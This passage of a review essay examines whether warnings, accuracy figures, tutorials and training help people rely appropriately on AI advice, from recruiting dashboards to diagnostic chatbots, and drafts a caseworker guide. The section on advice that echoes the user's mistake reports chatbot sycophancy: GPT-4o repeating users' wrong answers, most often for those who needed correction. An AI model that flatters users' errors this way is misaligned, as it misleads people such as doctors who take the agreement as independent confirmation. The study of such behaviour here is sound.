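Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. Each participant got one of five sets of cases, and the sets explained about 31% of the variation in how far people's trust was from the system's performance, compared with about 3% for the introductions. Part of the sets' effect comes from how this measure is calculated. If everyone answered 70 to every question, a person whose set of predictions was 70% accurate would look perfectly calibrated and a person whose set was 50% accurate would be 20 points off, although neither had reacted to anything.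 For the trust ratings themselves, which avoid this problem, the sets explained about 6% of the variation and the introductions about 5%.

The researchers also found no evidence that people got better at judging the system as they worked through the 15 cases. This isn't very surprising, since participants weren't told which predictions were right.

### A general caution for recruiters

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, did measure decisions. Their 93 participants, nine in ten of them students, acted as recruiters. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose the best five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The researchers built three errors into each set of ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and it underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title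 "Magister".

All participants read a basic description of the dashboard. One group also read a short account of how the software assesses applications, then a warning that such systems might make errors and that participants should check all relevant information before deciding. Another group read that EU data-protection law gives applicants the right not to be subject to a purely automated decision. They were told that they therefore had to verify the ratings, were responsible for the choice, and would have to answer questions about their reasons afterwards.

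| | Basic description only | Caution about errors | Reminder of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Correct choices out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Rating of own decisions, out of 5 | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

Participants who read the caution opened nearly twice as many detailed pages for the first job, but they did not choose significantly better applicants for either job. They thought they had chosen better, so a company that surveyed its recruiters after introducing this caution would probably conclude that it had worked.

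One possible reason is that the task was too easy and the experiment too small. All the groups averaged more than four correct choices out of five, and with about 30 people in each group, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 of a correct choice or more. Participants who opened a larger number of detailed pages tended to choose better, with a correlation of 0.49 for the first job. If opening those pages caused the better choices, opening seven more would add only about a quarter of a correct choice. The table shows a similar difference for the first job but not for the second.

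The wording may also be to blame, because it told people to check everything without indicating where the errors were. For the second job, checking increased most clearly in the transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot, where participants who had read the caution spent 32 seconds, compared with 15 in the control group. Those transcripts could not reveal any of the built-in errors. Participants who had read the caution spent less time than the control group on the applicants' overview pages, about half as long for the first job, though this could be chance. An instruction to compare each applicant's record with the essential requirements would have pointed them to at least two of the three errors.

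The reminder of responsibility had less effect. People who read it reported feeling more responsible, but they did not check significantly more. This is a little discouraging for the Wisconsin court's requirement that judges give independent reasons, since these participants also expected to explain themselves. However, Kupfer and colleagues mention earlier findings that people perform better when they are responsible for how they decide, but not when they are responsible only for the outcome. A student who expects a questionnaire is also under much less pressure than a judge who expects an appeal.

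Kupfer and colleagues report only the total number of correct choices, which does not separate over-reliance from under-reliance, so the caution could have reduced one and increased the other.

### Facts about the system that increased agreement with it

In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), Suresh, Lao and Liccardi reported results separately for right and wrong advice. They asked 175 adults which of two similar animals a picture showed (a leopard or a jaguar, for example) and which of two photographs contained more people. Participants answered some questions alone and others with a recommendation from a real image-recognition model. Four short videos were optional with some recommendations and required with others. The videos explained how the model works, what data it had learned from, how accurate it is on that type of picture, and the numbers behind each recommendation.

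| | Correct without a recommendation | Correct when the recommendation was right | Correct when the recommendation was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 59% | 91% | 22% |
| Crowds | 72% | 90% | 35% |

Participants agreed with the recommendations more often when they had to watch the videos than when they saw the recommendation alone. The increase was 8 percentage points for crowds and 4 points for animals, though the increase for animals could be chance. Suresh and colleagues report that all four kinds of information were associated with more agreement, whether the recommendation was right or wrong. So the videos probably both reduced under-reliance and increased over-reliance.

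Participants' reliance on the model was more reasonable than these results suggest. They learned from the videos that the model was 72% to 93% accurate, depending on the type of picture, but the researchers had chosen the questions so that half of the recommendations were wrong, which participants had little way of knowing. Someone who gets 59% of the animals right alone and learns that the model gets about 80% right has a good reason to follow it. If the model had been right 80% of the time and participants had responded to right and wrong recommendations as they did in the study, they would have scored about 77% on animals and 79% on crowds, better than they did alone on both.

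The model was more accurate on some types of picture than on others, but people who watched the videos about accuracy did not follow it more on those types. Some of the wrong recommendations also came with a warning sign, such as a dark or blurry photograph, or nearly equal probabilities for the two animals. Participants still followed most of these, rejecting 28% for animals and 41% for crowds, compared with 15% and 30% of wrong recommendations without such a sign.

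The effect of the video showing the model's low confidence seemed to depend on how well viewers had done on a maths and logic test. On the animal questions, high scorers who watched the video were more likely to reject low-confidence recommendations than high scorers who didn't, while low scorers who watched it were more likely to accept them. Most of these differences could be due to chance. People also chose whether to watch some of the videos, so those who did may have differed in other ways. Still, a reader who doesn't understand "51% against 49%" may plausibly take any precise number as a sign of quality.

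A printed accuracy figure may also lose its influence once people have used a system for a while. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) found that a model's stated accuracy affects how much lay people trust it, but that this effect can change with the accuracy they observe, according to an abstract listed by the Inclusive Design Research Centre. Caseworkers who never learn which flags were right have only the printed figure to go on.

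### Tutorials built from a model's own patterns

*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) tested longer lessons in three online experiments with 480 people each. Participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from reviews by people who had only imagined staying at the hotel. A fairly simple model classifies 86% of the reviews correctly, but people find the task very difficult.

In the first experiment, all participants except a control group took a tutorial, and then everyone judged 20 reviews without the model's help. Some tutorials gave a list of rules, for example that genuine reviews are more specific about rooms and locations and that invented ones contain more superlatives. In others, participants practised on ten reviews, guessing before they saw the right answer and the model's prediction, with the most influential words highlighted. Some participants did both.

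All the trained groups did better than the control group, but the difference was statistically significant only for those who had read the rules alone and those who had practised on randomly chosen reviews. Trained participants still reached only about 60% accuracy, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. No tutorial was significantly better than another. The group given both the rules and the practice was the most likely to call the tutorial useful (90%), but it was no more accurate than the rest.

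Everyone in the second experiment took that combined tutorial, and most then had help while judging reviews. Highlighting words typical of genuine reviews in one colour and words typical of invented ones in another raised accuracy from about 60% to about 70%. People who also saw the model's prediction, the rules, and a statement that the model was about 86% accurate scored highest, but not significantly higher than people who saw only the coloured words.

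These participants could have scored about 86% by accepting every prediction. Lai and colleagues report accuracy instead of reliance, but a score below 86% implies a minimum amount of under-reliance. Someone who scored 75% would have rejected at least 11 correct predictions in every 100, plus one more for each wrong prediction she rejected. A guide that made her more suspicious of the model would probably have lowered her score.

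The model had classified all ten practice reviews correctly, so the participants never saw it fail. Practice with failures made people check more in the Berlin simulator. It is less clear that failures would have helped here, because people were already rejecting too much good advice and had no gauge to check. The agency first needs to find out which mistake its staff are making.

Lai and colleagues had also watched 16 graduate students use the tutorials and interviewed them afterwards. All 12 who had practised on examples were confused about why certain words counted as signs of an invented review. Several memorised that "Chicago" was such a sign. The reason is that people who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places in it. A reader who knows this can tell when the rule will fail. In a review of a New York hotel, "Chicago" might be a specific comparison by someone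 who has stayed in both cities. The students who had only read the rules said there were too many to remember and wanted to keep them on the screen.

In the third experiment, Lai and colleagues tested training combined with coloured or plain highlights. Trained participants did better than untrained ones with every kind of highlight. A more advanced model, which was right 91% of the time, produced less helpful highlights than the simpler one. An agency that buys the more accurate system may therefore find it harder to write a useful guide to it.

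### Lessons about machine learning and about oneself

Staff who use several systems might prefer a lesson that applies to all of them. Chiang and Yin (2022) studied such lessons for lay people in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites their work in a list of factors that shape trust and reliance, which also includes first impressions and performance feedback.

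Suresh and colleagues provide some evidence on what such a lesson should contain. Among participants with a medium score on a machine-learning test, those who were good at maths and logic resisted wrong recommendations better after the compulsory videos than those who were not. Among people with similar maths and logic scores, those with medium machine-learning scores did no better than those with low ones. Only 19 people scored highly on both, and they did best but still followed many wrong recommendations. Participants were not randomly assigned to learn either subject, so this is weak evidence about teaching, but it suggests that a half-hour lesson would be more useful if it covered base rates and false positives rather than neural networks.

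An agency also can't rely on staff to identify who needs the lesson. When Suresh and colleagues asked participants to rate their own knowledge of machine learning, more people in the lowest-scoring group called themselves experts than in either other group.

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have tried to correct this kind of overconfidence with a tutorial on the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of less competent people to overrate their own ability. According to the subtitle of their paper *Knowing About Knowing*, an illusion of competence can hinder appropriate reliance on AI systems. Participants answered logic questions with an AI system, and the researchers analysed the tutorial's effect across two batches of questions (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2025, *User Interaction Dataset for CHI 2023 paper "Knowing About Knowing"*).

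This makes sense because a person who thinks she gets nine questions in ten right will reject advice from a system that gets eight right, even if she really gets six. A lesson that shows her own mistakes gives her a reason to listen. The risk is that the same lesson further lowers the confidence of people who already doubt themselves too much, such as the inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment. It would be safer to give each person a short test on cases with known answers and show them their score next to the system's.

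### Which type changed what people did

| Type of guidance | Version tested | What changed | Better at telling right advice from wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General caution | Errors might occur, so check everything (Kupfer and colleagues) | People opened more pages | No clear improvement |
| Overall accuracy figure | The model is approximately 86% accurate (Lai and colleagues) | No clear gain over coloured highlights alone | Not reported |
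| Accuracy by type of picture, with other facts | Four videos (Suresh and colleagues) | People agreed with the model more | No |
| Named region of failure | Small changes to a photograph can change the prediction (Ventura and colleagues) | Trust rose, perhaps because of the examples | Not measured |
| Practice with feedback | Ten reviews with answers (Lai and colleagues) | People judged reviews somewhat better without help | Not reported |

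The caution changed how much people checked, and the videos changed how often they agreed with the advice, but neither clearly improved their decisions. None of the guidance in the table demonstrably lowered reliance on right and wrong advice alike. The strong graphical warnings in the court experiment had roughly that effect when combined with feedback and incentives. The videos instead raised reliance on both right and wrong advice, which should worry anyone who publishes facts about a system to make its users careful.

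A named region of failure has the best argument in its favour, because it can tell people which advice to doubt. Take a made-up model that is right 80% of the time, 95% on clear photographs and 50% on blurry ones, which make up a third of the total. A user who is right 70% of the time on both kinds would score 80% by always following the model and 70% by always ignoring it. If she followed it on clear photographs and trusted herself on blurry ones, she would score almost 87%:

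(2/3 × 95%) + (1/3 × 70%) ≈ 87%

She can get this benefit only if she can recognise a blurry photograph and judge it better than the model does. If she gets just 45% of the blurry ones right and the model gets more, she should follow the model on those too, even if it often fails. A guide that says where a system fails should therefore also tell people what to do in those cases and why they can expect to do better than the system.

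Mozannar and colleagues have worked on teaching users the regions where a model fails. The Delft group has also tried a debugging exercise, in which people critically examine a system's performance before relying on it. This could help people discover such regions themselves. But someone who finds several faults and no pattern in them learns only that the system makes mistakes, which she already knew from the general caution.

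### How far these participants resemble professionals

How well the participants match real users depends on the system. A consumer app that checks moles has lay users, so the melanoma study's sample is close to the right one, though unusually well educated. Lai and colleagues chose hotel reviews partly because online workers come across fake reviews themselves. They considered these workers a worse substitute for people who make bail decisions or diagnoses, which require expertise.

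Only 10 of the 93 participants in the recruiting experiment had experience in human resources. Kupfer and colleagues expect professionals to be more confident and rely on a system less. They also argue, reasonably, that students resemble new recruiters, whom such a system may help most. The mammography experiment suggests that even experienced professionals tend to follow wrong advice, though an online experiment is a poor way to estimate how strong that tendency is at work.

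Online participants probably read guidance more carefully than staff do. Lai and colleagues disqualified anyone who failed their attention checks, and Suresh and colleagues kept only people who gave mostly consistent answers to repeated questions. Participants in all these experiments also got the guidance shortly before they needed it, whereas a recruiter may have read hers a year ago, on her first day.

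A recruiter who doubts a rating can phone the applicant or ask a colleague, whereas participants in the experiments had only the information on the screen. Guidance on what to check could therefore help more at work than it did in the laboratory, provided that people have time to follow it. Participants who read the caution opened about seven extra pages for ten applicants. At the same rate, a recruiter would have to open about 140 extra pages for each vacancy with 200 applicants.

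## Training physicians and students to question a chatbot's advice

A recruiting dashboard gives every applicant the same kind of rating, so a guide can explain what the rating means and how often it is wrong. Doctors and students now also consult chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text to write a reply to whatever the user types. A doctor who describes a patient might get a few paragraphs giving a likely diagnosis, the reasons for it and the tests to order next.

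### Advice without a threshold or an error rate

The benefits agency in the first section could work out that about 30% of its flags were right, because each claim was either flagged or not and investigators could count the correct flags. A chatbot's reply has no threshold and usually comes with no error rate. It also depends on how the user phrases the question, so two doctors can get different advice about the same patient. The nearest substitute for an error rate is often a benchmark score, the share of questions in a standard test that the model answers correctly. A doctor can't assume that the same share of answers will be right when she asks about her own patients in her own words.

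A chatbot's reply can also be partly right. If the diagnosis is correct but the recommended test is wrong, a doctor who follows both relies appropriately on the diagnosis but too much on the advice about the test.

The reasons in a chatbot's reply give the doctor something to check, which a bare score does not. If the chatbot bases a diagnosis on a fever, she can check the patient's chart for one. But the reply may leave out evidence against the diagnosis, and its fluent, assured language may convey more confidence than the advice deserves. Sánchez considers this effect of language plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

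*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which the format of the model's advice also had a large effect on how accurately physicians diagnosed radiology cases. Compared with physicians who had no advice, those who saw the model's standard answer were 5.0 percentage points more accurate and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate, though chance could explain either gain.

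### Twenty hours of training and three flawed answers

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues have run three trials with physicians in Pakistan who had taken courses on using LLMs. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one that ran from June to August 2025, in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

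The physicians could consult conventional reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which runs on a model OpenAI released in May 2024. They were free to ignore the chatbot. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the chatbot's recommendations for three of the six cases.

Three other physicians graded the answers without knowing who had received which advice. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, findings for and against each one, their final diagnosis and the next steps they proposed.

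| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Accuracy of the top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points.

Scores in the three flawed cases were probably lower than these averages. Both groups got sound advice on the other three cases. If they did equally well on those, the whole unadjusted gap of 11.6 points came from the flawed cases, where it would have been about 23 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The errors could not have misled the others, so the gap was probably even larger among those who read the advice.

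Both groups had taken the course, so the trial suggests that 20 hours of training did not remove automation bias, but it can't show that the training had no effect. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points to the same errors, or 30. To find out, the researchers would have had to give the flawed advice to some physicians who had not yet taken the course.

The trial also had no group without a chatbot. A physician who rejected all the flawed advice would still have had to solve three cases alone, while the comparison group had help with all six. Some of the 14 points may therefore come from the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. Another of the team's trials gives an idea of how large that loss could be.

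### What the chatbot was worth to trained physicians

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* compares physicians who could use the chatbot with those who had only conventional resources. The trial also used ChatGPT-4o and ran from December 2024 to May 2025, with 58 physicians completing it. Physicians with the chatbot scored an average of 71.4% per case and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

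If good advice is worth 27.5 points per case, losing it in three cases out of six lowers the average by about 14 points, which is the whole adjusted gap in the trial with planted errors. The two trials are not closely comparable, since scores were generally higher in the later one and its physicians received ready-made recommendations. But the calculation shows that the gap alone can't establish how often physicians adopted a planted error. Counting how many of them gave the chatbot's wrong diagnosis as their own would be more informative. Some probably did, because even very experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment.

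The trial with and without the chatbot has also led to claims about training that it can't support. Its abstract reports a "critical need for AI education", and LUMS, Qazi's university, describes training in evaluating AI output as essential for safe use. But all participating doctors were to have at least ten hours of training, according to the trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025). The trial therefore measured how access to a chatbot affected trained doctors, and can't show the effect of the training itself.

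In an earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), access to an LLM did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians. The physicians in Pakistan gained much more, and the course they took may be one reason. However, the two trials tested different physicians at different times, and chatbots help more when physicians do worse without them. The physicians in Pakistan who worked without one scored only 42.6%, so they had plenty of room to improve.

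ChatGPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. The physicians may have asked it worse questions than the researchers did or rejected good advice. In either case, a course that only made them more suspicious could have lowered their scores.

Yet the physicians did better than the chatbot in 31% of cases. Qazi explained that in these cases the AI seemed to have missed red flags (warning signs of a serious condition) and contextual factors. A guide for physicians could list examples of both.

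### A warning colour beside each answer

The team's third trial added a warning to each answer. Qazi, Ali and colleagues describe it in the June 2026 preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two trained physicians worked through six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, whose underlying model dates from November 2025. This time, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors for all participants.

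Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw two cues:

- A statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which was the same for every case.
- A numerical rating of the particular recommendation, with a red, orange or green signal.

The ratings came from three LLMs. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the researchers planned to ask Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 how confident they were in each recommendation and average the answers. An average below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy would produce a red signal, and an average at or above the benchmark but below 100% would produce an orange one. A green signal would require complete confidence from all three models.

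Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 90%. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% average 85%, so the physician is shown a red warning because of one model's low rating. Ratings of 96%, 95% and 94% average 95% and produce orange. The rule effectively gives the physician a threshold, which the chatbot's text doesn't provide.

The physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be very small or quite large. The score covers both sound and flawed recommendations, so it reflects any good advice that the cues led physicians to reject. If the whole benefit came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points in each.

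The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues, because the same physicians saw both. The rating of the individual answer seems more likely to have helped, since overall accuracy figures did little in the experiments with former jurors and hotel reviews. The benchmark figure was probably also misleading in this trial, where half of the recommendations contained errors. A trial with four groups would separate the effects if one group saw neither cue, one saw both, and the other two each saw a different cue.

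The signals may also work less well outside the trial. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, and other LLMs may easily detect mistakes that they would not make. In ordinary use, the chatbot's own model produces the errors, and models trained on similar text may share them. All three could then give the same wrong diagnosis with high confidence. A hospital that wants such a signal should test it on mistakes the chatbot has made in real use, and count both the mistakes that get no red signal and the sound answers that get one.

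Every physician in this trial had completed a course of at least ten hours, according to the registration. The benefit of 7.6 points was therefore among physicians who were already trained, which suggests that the training had left some avoidable errors. The trial doesn't show whether the cues would help untrained physicians more, or whether they could replace the course.

### Medical students before and after the chatbot

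Students might learn to question a chatbot more easily than physicians, since students have fewer habits to change. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) tested an exercise with 185 second-year medical students. After a lecture on what AI can and can't do, the students ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again.

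The chatbot helped more students than it harmed. Accuracy improved for 65, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Among those whose accuracy changed, more than a quarter did worse. The lecture did not prevent these declines, but it may have prevented other mistakes. The study could not test this because it had no group without the lecture.

Students who had started with the weakest answers benefited most. Part of this may be chance, because a student who does unusually badly on a first attempt tends to do better on a second, even without help.

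Hayden and colleagues also asked students how much the AI had influenced their reasoning. Students who improved and students who got worse both gave higher ratings than students whose accuracy did not change. The researchers conclude that students did not reliably distinguish helpful influence from harmful influence. That is probably true, since few people would keep a change they knew to be a mistake. But the ratings are weak evidence for it, because a student who changes a right answer to a wrong one on the chatbot's advice is right to say it influenced her. It would have been better to ask students how likely they thought it was that the change was an improvement.

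Hayden and colleagues recommend combining coursework with practice cases and teacher-led discussion. The discussion may be the most important part, because it could give students the feedback that most users of scores lack.

### A two-hour workshop for pupils

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pupils aged 13 to 15 who attended a two-hour workshop at a French middle school with 40 who did not. The workshop explained how LLMs produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. In small groups, the pupils then predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the reply and revised the prompt if necessary.

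Two days later, each pupil solved six science problems with a chatbot, mostly GPT-4o mini, a model from July 2024. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. The pupils did not know that three of the six prompts left out important information and were likely to get a vague or incomplete answer.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a prompt that lacked information | 66.7% | 51.5% |
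| Accepted a complete prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a prompt that lacked information | 27.9% | 59.2% |

The first and last rows together suggest that pupils who had not attended the workshop accepted a poor prompt and asked nothing further in about 48% of cases, compared with about 21% for those who had. The workshop group also got modestly higher marks for their final answers. They were not much more reluctant to use the good prompts, which suggests that the workshop did not just make them more suspicious in general. However, the study was too small to show clearly that the workshop affected the two kinds of prompt differently.

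The result is encouraging, but the two groups may have differed from the start. The school assigned whole classes according to their timetables, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test. The pupils who took it may have been more conscientious. A test after two days also doesn't show what they would remember after a year.

The workshop taught a narrower skill than physicians need. It taught pupils to check whether a prompt omits part of the problem, which they can often see by comparing it with the exercise sheet. But a complete prompt can still get a wrong answer, and the workshop did not teach pupils to check facts against other sources. A doctor could still use the same habit to check whether she has told the chatbot everything relevant about the patient.

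The pupils' descriptions of their attitudes and study habits did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot or how well they did. Trust questionnaires have the same problem, so a school that wants to know whether its workshop worked will have to watch what pupils do.

### Advice that echoes the user's mistake

A chatbot can also give bad advice by agreeing with a user who is wrong, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. The two later Qazi trials would have missed this problem because they gave physicians prewritten recommendations that could not change in response to a physician's opinion.

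In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tested training against sycophancy with 60 adults who had little chatbot experience. The participants ranked items by usefulness in an imaginary survival situation, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then gave a final ranking. They did this twice before training and twice afterwards.

All participants watched a video that introduced AI and mentioned sycophancy. A control group of 28 then learned five general rules for writing clear prompts. The other 32 learned more about how their own views could influence the chatbot, and were taught five rules meant to reduce sycophancy, such as leaving personal assumptions out of the prompt, asking for criticism and requesting evidence.

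The training against sycophancy had a limited effect. The chatbot became less likely to put a wrong item in the same position as the user had, with odds about a quarter of those predicted from the control group's results. But it repeated users' wrong items about as often as before, and the final rankings did not become significantly more accurate.

Participants who started with worse rankings also got worse advice, so those who most needed correction were the least likely to get it. A doctor who starts with a wrong diagnosis may have the same problem. If she types that she suspects pneumonia and the chatbot's answer is also pneumonia, she may take this as a second opinion even though her own guess influenced it. The Detroit line-up had a similar flaw, because the witness's choice was not independent of the face search.

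This complicates the common advice to make a decision before consulting a system. Writing down a diagnosis first makes it easier for a doctor to notice when the chatbot has changed her mind, but including it in the prompt can lead the chatbot to repeat it. She can write it down but leave it out of the prompt, giving the chatbot only the findings and asking what could explain them. If the answers differ, she can ask what evidence would distinguish between the two diagnoses. The rule about leaving out assumptions is consistent with this approach, although the experiment did not test that rule separately from the other four.

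### Guidance for systems that answer in text

A hospital can measure its chatbot's error rate even if the vendor doesn't supply one. It needs past cases with known diagnoses, a standard way of putting them to the chatbot, and doctors to grade the replies. Suppose the doctors grade 200 replies and find serious errors in 20, or 10%. If 12 of those errors are among the 40 cases with red flags, the error rate is 30% for those cases and 5% for the rest. If the hospital has also checked that its doctors do better than the chatbot on red-flag cases, it could advise them in its guide to work through these cases themselves before reading the chatbot's reply.

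The graders should also record the kind of error. If most replies name the right diagnosis but some recommend a drug that the patient is already taking, an instruction to compare the recommendation with the medication list will help more than a warning about wrong diagnoses. The flawed replies could also serve as practice cases, since people in the control-room experiments checked more after practicing with wrong output. Qazi's trials used flawed replies only to test physicians who had finished their training.

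The figures apply only to the model and prompts the hospital tested. Doctors who write their own prompts may get worse results than they would with a standard one, so the graders should include some of the prompts doctors actually use. They also need to repeat at least part of the exercise whenever the vendor changes the model, which can happen without any change on the doctor's screen.

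## What a guide for non-experts should say, with a worked example

A hospital would have to grade hundreds of chatbot replies before it could write a useful guide. The benefits agency in the first section has an easier job. Suppose its investigators have checked 1,000 claims in one office and found, as in that section, that the tool flagged 135 claims, 40 of them improper, and missed another 10 improper claims. The agency wants a one-page guide for its caseworkers.

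### One page for the benefits tool

The better wordings in the table, read from top to bottom, make up the guide. The last column shows what supports each item: experiments ("evidence"), an argument nobody has tested directly ("reasoning"), or only a legal requirement ("law only").

| Item | Poor wording | Better wording | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a flag predicts | The tool detects fraudulent claims. | A flag means that a claim resembles past claims that our investigators found improper. It does not mean that the claimant lied. | Reasoning |
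| Meaning in counts | The tool is 89.5% accurate. | Of 135 flagged claims, about 40 are improper. Of 135 claims without a flag, one or two are. | Evidence |
| Both kinds of error | The tool can make mistakes. | About 95 of every 135 flags are wrong. The tool also misses about 10 of every 50 improper claims. | Reasoning |
| Where it works, and for whom it doesn't | Experts have validated the tool. | We checked these figures in this office in June 2026. They may be wrong for other offices. The tool wrongly flags many people with irregular earnings, so compare their payslips with the weeks they claimed for. | Reasoning |
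| What it does not see | The tool lacks context. | The tool does not read letters, payslips or notes of phone calls. Check whether one of them explains the discrepancy. | Reasoning |
| Permitted and forbidden uses | The tool only supports your decision. | Use flags to choose which claims to check. Never refuse, cut or delay a payment because of a flag. Refuse only for reasons you could give if the tool did not exist. | Reasoning |
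| Your own view first | Use your professional judgement. | Read the claim and record your finding before you open the tool's result. If you then change your finding, name the document that changed your mind. | Evidence |
| Whether you may override | You remain responsible for all decisions. | You may disagree with the tool, whether or not it flagged the claim. | Law only |
| How to override | Justify any override in full. | Write one sentence on what you found. Do the same when you agree with the tool. | Reasoning |
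| Whom to tell, version and date | Report problems to your manager. | Guide 3, September 2026, for tool version 2.1. If your screen shows another version, or the tool repeats a mistake, call extension 214. | Reasoning |

Experiments support only two of the ten items, and only partly. The guide includes the permission to override because the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard its output. None of the experiments described so far tested whether reminding staff of this permission changes what they do.

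The page omits the overall accuracy figure of 89.5%, though it is true, because a caseworker may well take it as an endorsement. Cao, Liu and Huang mention an earlier study in which any stated accuracy made people rely on an AI more, even 50% on a yes-or-no task, which is no better than a coin toss. But a page that gave only the 95 wrong flags could lead her to ignore flags altogether, so the guide also gives the figure for claims without a flag. She can then compare 40 with one or two and see that a flag is worth following up.

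Caseworkers can use the date and place of the check to judge whether the figures still apply to them. In its guidelines for criminal justice agencies, the CSG Justice Center, a US policy organisation, recommends a local validation study, for which about 500 people would probably be enough. It says agencies should repeat the study at least every five years, or sooner after a major change in policy or population. For the benefits tool, based on a check of 1,000 claims, the true number of improper claims per 135 flags is probably between 30 and 50. With a check of 500, the range would widen to between 25 and 55. The word "about" is enough to convey this uncertainty to a caseworker, but the agency should keep the range on file.

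The rule on refusals comes from the Detroit cases, where the notice left out what detectives needed besides a match. Under the rule on recording decisions, staff write one sentence whether they agree or disagree with the system, because staff who have to justify only their disagreements can save time by agreeing.

### What counts can and can't do

Psychologists call counts of this kind natural frequencies. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) gives an example about heroin. In a population of 100,000, 10 people are addicted. All 10 have fresh needle pricks, as do 190 of the other 99,990, so 10 of the 200 people with needle pricks, or 5%, are addicted. In percentages, the same problem has a base rate of 0.01%, a 100% chance of needle pricks for people who are addicted and a 0.19% chance for everyone else, and very few people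 can work out the 5% from those figures.

McDowell and Jacobs pooled about twenty years of such experiments in a 2017 meta-analysis. According to Weber and colleagues, an average of 4% of participants solved the problems when given percentages and 24% when given counts. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016), an earlier version presented at a conference, used 90 results from 30 papers. The advantage of counts was smaller when both versions of a problem came with a diagram.

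Counts therefore made correct answers about six times as common, but three people in four still answered incorrectly. The general public may do worse. In three studies reported in *The impact of problem domain on Bayesian inferences*, only 14% to 17% of participants solved problems written in counts.

One explanation researchers give for the failures is that people turn counts back into probabilities. Weber and colleagues gave 180 students, most of them training to teach maths, one problem in percentages and one in counts. About half converted the counts into probabilities before calculating. Across the two problems in the study, 61% of the students who kept the counts got the right answer, compared with 9% of those who converted them. The students chose their own method, but those with the strongest mathematical training used counts about as often as the rest, so ability alone probably doesn't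 explain the gap.

*Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* points to evidence that performance drops sharply when a problem takes more than one step of arithmetic, however simple. *Perspectives on the 2 × 2 Matrix* attributes the difficulty to how the problems group people. The heroin problem groups people by whether they are addicted, but its question is about everyone with needle pricks. In a study of 342 college students, Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, found that presenting information as counts mainly helped those already good with numbers, who presumably need a guide least.

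A guide can avoid most of these difficulties by giving the finished count, such as "Of 135 flagged claims, about 40 are improper." This requires no arithmetic and starts from what the caseworker can see, which is the flag. If the guide instead said that the tool flags 40 of 50 improper claims and 95 of 950 proper ones, she would have to realize that she needs the total number of flags, add 40 and 95, and compare the sum with 40.

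Participants in those experiments had to work out the answer themselves, so the 24% doesn't predict how many caseworkers would understand the page. The experiments also don't show that people who understand a count make better decisions. In the bail experiment with 246 court staff, showing a rate as a frequency instead of a percentage made no difference to recommendations.

*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) came closer to testing decisions. Fifty people, mostly young and well educated, judged whether the moles in 15 photographs were cancerous, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. Some also saw the AI's confidence, as a percentage or in counts. Only those who saw counts were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when its confidence was higher. Yet when the AI was wrong and disagreed with their first answer, the people who saw counts still switched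 in 12 of 21 cases, compared with 8 of 18 for people who saw no confidence figure, a difference that could easily be chance. One likely reason is that the AI was very confident about one of its three mistakes, which gave people who took its confidence seriously a good reason to follow it.

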